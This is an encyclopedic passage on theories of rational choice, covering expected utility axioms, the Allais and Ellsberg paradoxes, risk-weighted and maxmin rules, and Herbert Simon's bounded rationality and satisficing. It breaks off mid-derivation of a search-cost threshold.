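# Rationality beyond expected utility maximisation: proposals, objections and the debates that shaped them

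## Expected utility as the definition of a rational choice, 1944 to 1954

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. By its standard definition, a choice is rational if it maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The definition took its modern form between 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for it in a book on the theory of games, and 1954, when the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities are not given. Since then economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed widening or replacing the definition. Some would drop an axiom, some would account for the time and effort that thinking takes, some would judge a whole policy instead of a single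 act, and some ask what rationality means for a group.

Economists have used expected utility to answer two questions that are easily confused: what standard a rational choice should meet, and how people or machines in fact choose. People often depart from expected utility, which counts against it as a prediction but does not settle whether they would do better to follow it. Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972), compared his postulates with logic. Logic describes how people reason only crudely, since people make mistakes, and is mainly useful for exposing inconsistencies among their beliefs. Savage wanted his postulates chiefly for the same purpose, "to police my own decisions for consistency".

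### A decision with numbers

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone setting out on a long walk who has two options, to take an umbrella or to leave it at home. The walker cannot control whether it rains, and theorists call rain and no rain the states. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more the walker prefers that outcome.

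| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

If an option leads to outcomes with utilities u₁, …, uₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

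The choice depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. Suppose another walker ranks the outcomes in the same way but has utilities of 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker should leave it at home. For the calculation to mean anything, the distances must correspond to something in the walker's preferences.

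Money is an inadequate measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not, although its average payout is 10,000 ducats for both. Each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Bentham and later utilitarians took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now mostly treat it as a measure of preference.

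The axioms of 1944 offered a reason to maximise expected utility that applies to a single choice. An older argument for taking the average relied on the long run. A gambler who makes the same bet over and over will almost certainly have average winnings per bet close to the expected value. But people choose a career or a spouse once, or a few times at most. The older argument also assumes that a win adds the same utility however much the gambler has already won, which Bernoulli's point about money makes doubtful.

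### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries. A lottery is any option that yields particular outcomes with known probabilities, and those outcomes may be lotteries too. Let A ≻ B mean that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B that one or the other holds. Let pA + (1 − p)C be the lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The 1944 list of axioms was longer than today's, which Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, trace to a 1953 paper by Herstein and Milnor. Today's list has four conditions.

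- Completeness: for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In symbols, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p such that B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.
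- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For any C and any p greater than 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking to get something better. The idea behind independence is that someone who prefers an apple to a pear should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or a plum to a coin toss for a pear or a plum, because they would never get the plum together with the other fruit. Objections to independence began in 1953.

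Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what mathematicians call a representation theorem: whenever preferences satisfy such axioms, each outcome can be given a number so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected value of those numbers. David Poole and Alan Mackworth sketch a proof in *Preferences and Utility*, part of *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, every prize in a lottery can be replaced with its equivalent gamble. Multiplying out the probabilities then reduces any lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the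 lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome.

Comparisons with gambles give the distances between the numbers their meaning. The first walker's 5 for carrying the umbrella is halfway between 0 and 10, which means that this walker is indifferent between carrying it for certain and an even chance of being dry and free or wet. Leaving the umbrella at home offers only a 0.4 chance of being dry and free, so the first walker prefers to carry it. The second walker's 4, on a scale from 2 to 8, means that a one-third chance of being dry and free would be as good as carrying the umbrella, so this walker prefers the 0.4 chance and leaves it at home.

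The numbers 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale were an arbitrary choice. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does xu + y for any positive x and any y, and no other transformation preserves every comparison of expected utilities. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Tripling the first walker's utilities and adding 7 changes 5 against 4 into 22 against 19, which does not change the advice. Each scale comes from one person's preferences and has its own unit and zero, so the theorem provides no way to compare a utility of 10 for Alice with a utility of 10 for Bob.

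### A pattern of preferences, with any goals

An agent meets the axioms if its preferences fit together in the right way, and it need not do any arithmetic. Blume and Easley remark that the belief that the mind runs a utility-maximising algorithm is a straw man created by critics. Nor does the theorem establish that the agent has utilities and probabilities in any deeper sense. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have pointed out that one can also describe the same agent as failing to maximise expected utility, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. It takes a further argument to justify describing the agent as an expected utility maximiser instead.

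The axioms also don't restrict what a person may want. The rationality they define is instrumental, meaning that it consists in choosing means that serve one's ends, whatever those are. A parent who would die to save a child can satisfy the axioms, and so can a miser. Poole and Mackworth imagine Chris, who badly wants a toy that costs $30, would also like one that costs $20, and cares little for money otherwise. With $29, Chris would gladly stake $9 to win $1 on the toss of a fair coin. The bet is terrible by the usual standards of prudence with money, but winning would let Chris buy the better toy, and losing would still leave enough for the other one. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes made the general point in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955). They held that one can give purely formal conditions for rational preference, much as logic gives formal conditions for consistent belief,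 but that no particular values follow from them.

### Savage's probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, as roulette does. For choices without given probabilities, such as a bet on an election, Savage set out to derive both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

In one of Savage's examples, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it straight into the bowl either gives a six-egg omelet or ruins the five good eggs. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg. Savage defined an act as a rule that attaches a consequence to each state of the world, so "break it into the bowl" is the pair "six-egg omelet if good, no omelet if rotten".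 This description doesn't include the probability that the egg is rotten.

Savage inferred a person's probabilities from their choices between bets. Suppose someone has a brown egg and a white egg and is offered a dollar for picking a good one. If they bet on the brown egg, then for that person the brown egg is more likely to be good than the white one. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, gives the general definition. For any two consequences c and d, where d is better, event E is not more probable than event F if the person does not prefer "d if E happens, otherwise c" to "d if F happens, otherwise c". This definition requires that the choice of event not depend on the size of the prize, which Savage assumed as one of his postulates.

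Savage based another postulate on what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman is considering buying a property and thinks its value depends partly on the next presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision beyond logic was so readily accepted, except perhaps the ordering of preferences.

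Savage proved from seven postulates that there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, such that the person prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Independence is an axiom in the standard version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but Savage derived it as a theorem. In his theory, probability measures personal confidence, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. His proof requires a great many imaginary acts, because for every outcome there must be an act that produces it in every state of the world. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, there must be an act that delivers it even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

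### A money pump and a Dutch book

Savage defended transitivity by describing his discomfort at violating it. When he found that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he caught himself in a logical contradiction, and he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes gave a more concrete argument in 1955, using an example they credited to Norman Dalkey. Later writers called it a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with less than it began with.

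Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay $10 to swap a painting for one she prefers. She owns A. A dealer offers her C for A plus $10, then B for C plus $10, then A for B plus $10. She accepts each offer and ends up with the painting she started with, $30 poorer. If her preferences do not change, the dealer can repeat the three trades indefinitely, and her losses have no limit.

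A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs, much as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose him money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. He would then consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and the same price fair for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells him both, he pays $120 and gets back $100, so he loses $20 whether or not it rains. If he had set both probabilities at 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought the two tickets from him for $80 and collected $100.

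The example assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the bettor. Savage saw this as a drawback of defining probability by betting odds, because the definition works only if the stakes are tiny or utility is linear in money. His own method requires only the bettor's choice of which event to bet on.

Blume and Easley read both arguments as appeals to introspection, which rely on readers agreeing that they would not fall into such a trap. Such appeals give some support to transitivity and the laws of probability as norms. They are not evidence that people's actual preferences are transitive, although economics textbooks often use them that way. The two examples also don't prove that every departure from the axioms leads to a loss.

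### What the theory takes for granted

According to Blume and Easley, expected utility so dominated the study of choice under uncertainty that work on alternatives remained marginal for twenty years. But the assumptions that later critics attacked were easy to see even then, and Savage discussed most of them himself.

Completeness is the most obvious axiom to question. Poole and Mackworth give the usual defence, that an agent has to act and in acting at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. But a person torn between two careers may pick one without preferring it or finding the two exactly equal. By Savage's test for indifference, two options are equal only if an arbitrarily small bonus added to either would decide the choice, and an extra $10 a year would not settle most people's choice between careers. Savage considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable. He guessed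 that this would be unproductive, but granted that only an enthusiastic exploration could show whether it was.

Savage's postulates also give the agent an exact probability for every event. Savage conceded that he could give only a rough probability that the next president would be a Democrat. He did not think that assigning probabilities to the possible probabilities would help, because averaging over them yields a single exact number again.

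The theory also assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. Savage treated a series of decisions as a single choice of a plan, made in advance for every contingency. Taken literally, this means that a person makes only one decision in a lifetime, choosing a plan for all of it. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on human beings, who cannot even plan a picnic or play chess in this way. In practice, people isolate a small problem and apply the theory to it, but he could state no general rule for how to isolate one.

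Savage's agent is also logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. Savage listed the decimal expansion of pi among the things a person might be uncertain about, but then called the example anomalous because anyone could in principle work out the digits. Someone who has not computed the ten-thousandth digit might sensibly treat all ten possibilities as equally likely, but the theory does not allow for this kind of doubt.

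The theory also assumes a single chooser. Savage was willing to count families, corporations and nations as persons, because organisations sometimes behave like individuals, but his theorem starts from a single ordering of preferences. When the members of a group disagree, the theorem provides no way to combine their preferences into one ordering, and their separate utilities have no common unit in which to compare them.

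The last assumption is that only acts are evaluated. An act in Savage's sense may be an elaborate plan, but the theory still ranks it as a single option against the alternatives. It does not evaluate the habit, rule of thumb or computer program that produced the choice.

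## Rules that give up an axiom, from 1953

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris on the theory of risk. Over lunch the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, call this exchange one of the most famous incidents in behavioural economics. Allais published his criticism in 1953, objecting to expected utility both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of behaviour.

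### The Allais choices

In the usual version of the problem, someone chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes the usual reasoning. A guarantees a fortune, and the chance of a larger one doesn't make up for the risk of ending up with nothing. Between C and D, the person will probably get nothing either way, and the chances of winning are nearly the same, so it makes sense to go for the larger prize.

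No utility function yields both preferences. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. An expected utility maximiser who prefers A to B must have

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.1u₅ + 0.9u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Bernoulli's point about the value of money is therefore no help here.

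These choices violate the independence axiom. A and B both include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that million with nothing turns A into C and B into D. Independence requires that making the same change to both options not alter the preference between them.

### Savage's correction

Savage agreed that his choices were inconsistent, and he changed one of them. He imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. His prizes were half the size of those below.

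| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. The choices matter only for tickets 1 to 11, where the two decisions are identical. In each, Savage had to decide whether to give up a certain prize for a 10 in 11 chance of one five times as large, and he found that he would not. He therefore kept his preference for A and switched from D to C, although he still felt drawn to D.

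Savage wrote that in switching he had "corrected an error". The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) quotes him as granting that in one important sense preferences cannot be wrong, since they are entirely subjective. His mistake was to combine A with D. He regarded his liking for the certain prize as a matter of taste, and someone with other tastes could consistently choose B and D.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's reasoning is a sound example of how a person can come to satisfy an axiom by reflection, without first believing that rationality requires it. But it will persuade only people who agree that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant. Allais thought these tickets mattered because they make A a certainty. In *A Million for Sure*, Szpiro quotes his complaint that people accept the axiom because "they do not realize all the implications", some of which may be quite irrational.

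Two experiments that MacCrimmon published in 1968 count against the idea that anyone who thinks over the Allais choices will side with Savage, though they can't determine what is rational. Buchak (2017) describes them in *Replies to Commentators*. MacCrimmon asked people to choose between the Allais options and then to say which of two prepared arguments was more logical, one based on the sure-thing principle and one defending A and D. In the first experiment, 40% chose A and D, but 80% preferred the argument for them. In the second, which described the options in more qualitative terms, the figures were roughly 40% and 50%.

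One can also defend expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. Someone who gets nothing from B will regret passing up a certain million, but someone who gets nothing from D never had that option. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the proof above no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about this defence. First, if any difference between situations can make two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choices can violate the axioms, and the theory becomes trivial. Second, the agent may need preferences about impossible things, such as regretting the loss of a certain million in a choice that never included one.

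### Risk-weighted expected utility

Allais proposed a rule that takes a gamble's expected utility and adds a term for how spread out and lopsided its possible utilities are. In the 1980s economists developed a different family of rules, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak turned one of these rules into an account of rational choice called risk-weighted expected utility.

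Buchak motivates risk-weighted expected utility theory with two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by saying that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

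In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that explaining all caution in this way also has absurd consequences when the stakes are larger. If an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

Buchak's rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each step up to the next better one. It multiplies each step by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If a gamble's outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁, …, uₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

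u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability. With that function, Bob values the coin toss as much as a certain 0.5² × $100 = $25.

The same function yields the Allais choices if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

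- A: 1.
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D: 0.1² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.02.

This agent prefers A to B and D to C. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight of the first million, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

Buchak's theory keeps completeness and transitivity but restricts the sure-thing principle to acts whose outcomes rank the states in the same order. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the Allais gambles, because ticket 1 is worse than tickets 12 to 100 in B and better in C. Buchak proved a representation theorem for these weaker axioms. The agent's preferences fix the probabilities and utilities, as in Savage's theorem, and also the function r.

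Buchak defends the rule by appealing to instrumental rationality. To choose means to their ends, people must judge how much they value each possible outcome and how likely each act is to produce it. Expected utility theory leaves both judgments to the agent. But two people could agree on all the values and probabilities and still disagree about whether a guarantee of something moderately good serves their ends better than a chance of something excellent. Buchak argues that this third judgment also belongs to the agent, and that requiring r(p) = p imposes one answer on everyone. Her rule still requires that a better chance of a good outcome never make a gamble worse, and that no gamble be worth less than its worst outcome or more than its best.

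A defender of expected utility can reply that averaging follows from the axioms and so needs no separate justification. This reply depends on whether rationality requires independence, and the Allais choices are a reason to doubt that it does.

### A million dollars as a gamble

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that Buchak's theory may not support the Allais choices. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because its owner may still fall ill, lose it in a crash or make a lifelong friend. This does not matter in expected utility theory, where replacing a group of outcomes with their average never changes a gamble's value. Under Buchak's rule, such a replacement can change the value. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 has a value of 5/9. The lower two outcomes on their own amount to an even chance of 0 or 1, which has a value of 1/4.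 Replacing them with that 1/4 lowers the value of the whole gamble to 4/9. Buchak accepts that her rule applies only to fully described outcomes.

Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced the prizes with bell curves of possible lives, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A was now worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, while D remained ahead of C. The agent preferred the riskier option both times, as an expected utility maximiser with these utilities would. They then tried other powers of p, but as the exponent rose, C overtook D before A overtook B, so none of these functions gave the common choices.

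Some functions did work with narrower curves. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 gave the common pair. But a person with such narrow curves would have to be almost certain that life with the million would turn out better than the life they expected without it. Thoma and Weisberg also think p² is already extreme. Someone with that function who values every dollar equally would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

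In response, Buchak proposed lopsided curves, on which a million dollars probably leads to a very good life, with a small chance of a bad one, and getting nothing probably leads to a bad life, with a small chance of a very good one. With these curves, and with $5 million worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, p² gave the common choices at spreads of up to 0.17. She also argued that people take the problem at face value, as they do other thought experiments, and treat the money as good in itself. On that reading, the problem is meant to bring out a kind of reasoning that expected utility leaves out and the original calculation captures. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, rejected both replies. The lopsided curves show that the theory can accommodate the choices, but the result depends on guesses about how people picture their lives with and without a fortune.

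The philosopher James Joyce explained the Allais choices by two tendencies that he and Buchak both regard as irrational. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and the description of a problem can change what they count as a loss. For example, people offered a certain million may think of it as already theirs. Buchak cites a 2003 study in which Oliver gave 38 people a health version of the problem. Fourteen made choices like those Allais described, and seven of them gave reasons for both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's explanation, and three mixed them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some people make the Allais choices for the reasons Buchak defends, though it doesn't show whether those reasons are good.

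Other critics consider more than one choice at a time. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that for agents who evaluate whole courses of action, Buchak's rule will prescribe nearly the same choices as expected utility. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a money pump against someone who makes the Allais choices.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged a different part of Savage's theory, the assumption that a rational agent has an exact probability for every event. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a bet pays $100 if the ball has the right colour. The table gives the possible chances of winning each bet.

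| Bet | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Suppose they assign black a probability b. The first preference implies that b is less than 1/3. In the second choice, the probability of black or yellow is 2/3 and that of red or yellow is 1 − b, so the preference implies that b is more than 1/3. No value of b satisfies both conditions.

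These choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, and the two pairs differ only in what that payment is. Buchak's function r does not allow for these choices either, because her agent also has a single probability for black and always prefers the better chance of the same prize.

Other examples also suggest that a single probability can leave out something that matters to a rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one from Gärdenfors and Sahlin about betting on tennis. The bettor knows that the players in one match are evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in another. She has no reason to favour anyone in either match, so she gives each player a probability of 1/2, yet it seems reasonable to bet on the first match and not on the second. Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube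 of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what evidence would justify an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

### The worst case over a set of priors

A prior is a person's probabilities before taking in new evidence. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent with a set of priors instead of one. Following their maxmin rule, the agent calculates each act's expected utility under every prior, takes the lowest result as the act's value, and chooses the act with the highest value.

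For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, each bet's value is its lowest chance of winning in the table. Red is worth 1/3 and black 0, while red or yellow is worth 1/3 and black or yellow 2/3. The rule therefore gives both common preferences.

Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness but had to weaken independence, as the urn example shows. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, because either colour might be missing. If a fair coin decides which bet the agent holds, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever is in the urn. The mixture is therefore worth more than either bet, but independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either.

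Considering only the worst case can seem too pessimistic. One alternative rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, and gives the common choices as long as the highest gets less than half the weight. Another averages the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under the agent's best estimate of the probabilities. Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed that the agent rate the priors by how well evidence supports them, and apply the maxmin rule only to those above some threshold of reliability. For the evenly matched tennis players, only priors close to 1/2 would pass. For the unknown players, a prior that gives one of them almost no chance might also pass, so a bet on that player would be worth little.

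Outside such examples, the agent must decide which priors to include without guidance from the rule. Other economists and philosophers have used sets of priors to drop completeness instead. In infra-Bayesianism, a later theory of learning agents, the agent also plans for the worst case over a set of possibilities.

### Whether rational belief needs a prior

Schmeidler departed from Savage's theory more because of how it treats belief than because of the choices people make. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue that having consistent probabilities and updating them by Bayes's rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. They accept maximising expected utility when a person has well-founded probabilities, but reject the view, common in economics, that a rational person has such probabilities for everything.

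To show that consistency is not sufficient for rationality, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates correctly, and because he gave no probability to being less than brilliant, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

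The case against necessity starts with an example of two coins. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger hands you another coin that you know nothing about. Symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2 for heads with either coin, but only the figure for your own coin rests on evidence. A single prior does not distinguish between the two cases.

The coins have a symmetry that suggests a probability, but a coming war has no such symmetry. Past wars are too unlike one another to provide a frequency, and we know too much about war and peace to treat them as equally likely. Even a Martian who knew nothing about wars on Earth would not be rational to settle on 50%. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes more rational to admit that one lacks the information for a probability than to invent one.

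A Bayesian might answer that Savage's axioms reveal a prior in any rational person's choices. Gilboa and colleagues reply that completeness differs from the other main axioms. Transitivity can give someone a reason for a preference, because reasons to prefer f to g and g to h combine into a reason to prefer f to h. Completeness requires a preference between f and h without supplying any reason for one. Money-pump arguments do not persuade them either. In their view, someone who falls for a money pump has misunderstood her situation by mistaking a step in a series of trades for a final outcome, and this does not prove that her preferences are irrational.

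Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) defended the Bayesian view in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. They argued that anyone who accepts the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as caring about sunk costs or avoiding information.

With the urn, a maxmin agent may prefer to avoid free information. Suppose she can find out whether the ball is yellow before choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, and she updates each of her priors by Bayes's rule, the lowest chance of red is 1/3 and the lowest chance of black is 0, so she will choose "red or yellow". Before the draw, however, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for that bet and 2/3 for "black or yellow". If she foresees her choice, she will prefer not to be told, and would even pay to avoid finding out. Defenders of the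 rule can propose other ways of updating, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, complain that the theories lack a useful way to update.

They also offered a simpler explanation of the Ellsberg choices. In everyday life the person offering a bet may have rigged it, so it is sensible to be wary of unknown odds, and people carry this habit into experiments where nobody can cheat. This could explain the behaviour, but it does not answer the argument from the two coins, which concerns what the evidence supports. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) later credited Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They granted that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form beliefs in the first place.

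## Herbert Simon and the rationality of good-enough choices, from 1955

Buchak's rule and the maxmin rule each give up an axiom, but anyone who follows either rule must still list the options, work out what each might lead to and compute a value for each. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the assumption that people can do this. He wanted to define rational choice for creatures with the information and computing power that people and other animals actually have. Two years later he named the idea bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by agents with limited time, memory, information or computing power.

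Simon pointed out how much a person would have to know to choose as economic theory describes. She must foresee every possible outcome exactly, rank all the outcomes, and usually give each a probability. She must also choose from the full range of options, though real people consider only a few. Even chess is too complex for this, although its rules are known and nothing is left to chance. Simon estimated from two middle-game positions that there were about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he could cut the number of lines he examined to fewer than 100.

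Simon argued first that no evidence showed people performing the classical calculations in choices of any complexity. He also thought his definitions might serve as norms, especially for problems too large for any computer.

### Satisficing

Simon's alternative became known as satisficing, a word Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, trace to Northumbrian dialect. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the least that counts as good enough, and examines options one at a time until one meets it. In Simon's example, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers it.

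One might object that a seller who regards $16,000 and $25,000 simply as satisfactory is ignoring her own preference for the higher price. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so she may never get to choose between those two prices.

The aspiration level also changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search is likely to end. A more persistent searcher may keep the same level and look for new kinds of options instead.

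Satisficing does not require complete preferences. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is may be unable to trade these off against one another. She can still set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all. Simon suggested the same method for groups, which could look for an option that gives every member an acceptable result, although there may not be one.

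### Good results and good procedures

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the given circumstances, however the agent arrived at it. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

Suppose someone wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The substantively rational choice is that diet, while procedural rationality concerns the method of finding it. Standard methods can find the best answer to this problem. But suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. There are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and the number grows extremely fast as cities are added. Simon argued that prescribing the best solution is pointless if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. He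 thought a theory of rationality for such problems should instead identify efficient ways to find good solutions.

Simon had worked on such a procedure for deciding how much a factory should produce. He and his colleagues assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve, which made the best plan easy to compute. They expected the best plan in this simplified model to be a good plan for the factory, even though they did not believe that real costs had exactly this shape. Other analysts kept more of the detail and searched for a satisfactory plan. Simon counted both approaches as satisficing.

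Some human habits fail this test. Simon described experiments in which people predicted the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X and 30% O. Someone who always predicts X will be right 70% of the time. Most people looked for patterns and guessed X about 70% of the time, which made them right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Limited computing power does not justify this, because always predicting X is also easier. However, someone who doesn't know that the sequence is random has some reason to look for a pattern.

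### Optimisation with search costs

Many economists reply that satisficing is a form of optimisation. If searching takes time, effort or money, a person who maximises expected utility will also stop before she has seen every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 2004 that boundedly rational procedures are "fully optimal" once one counts the cost of computation.

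Suppose a seller pays a cost c for each offer she receives, and each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants the highest price after costs. Simon's rule for such problems, in the appendix to his 1955 paper, is that the lowest price worth accepting equals what she can expect to get, after further costs, if she keeps searching.

Call that price t, and suppose the seller has an offer of exactly t. If she refuses it, she pays c for another. The new offer is better with probability 1 − t, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − t)/2 on average. If it is worse, she refuses it and continues to search, which is again worth t. Searching on is therefore worth

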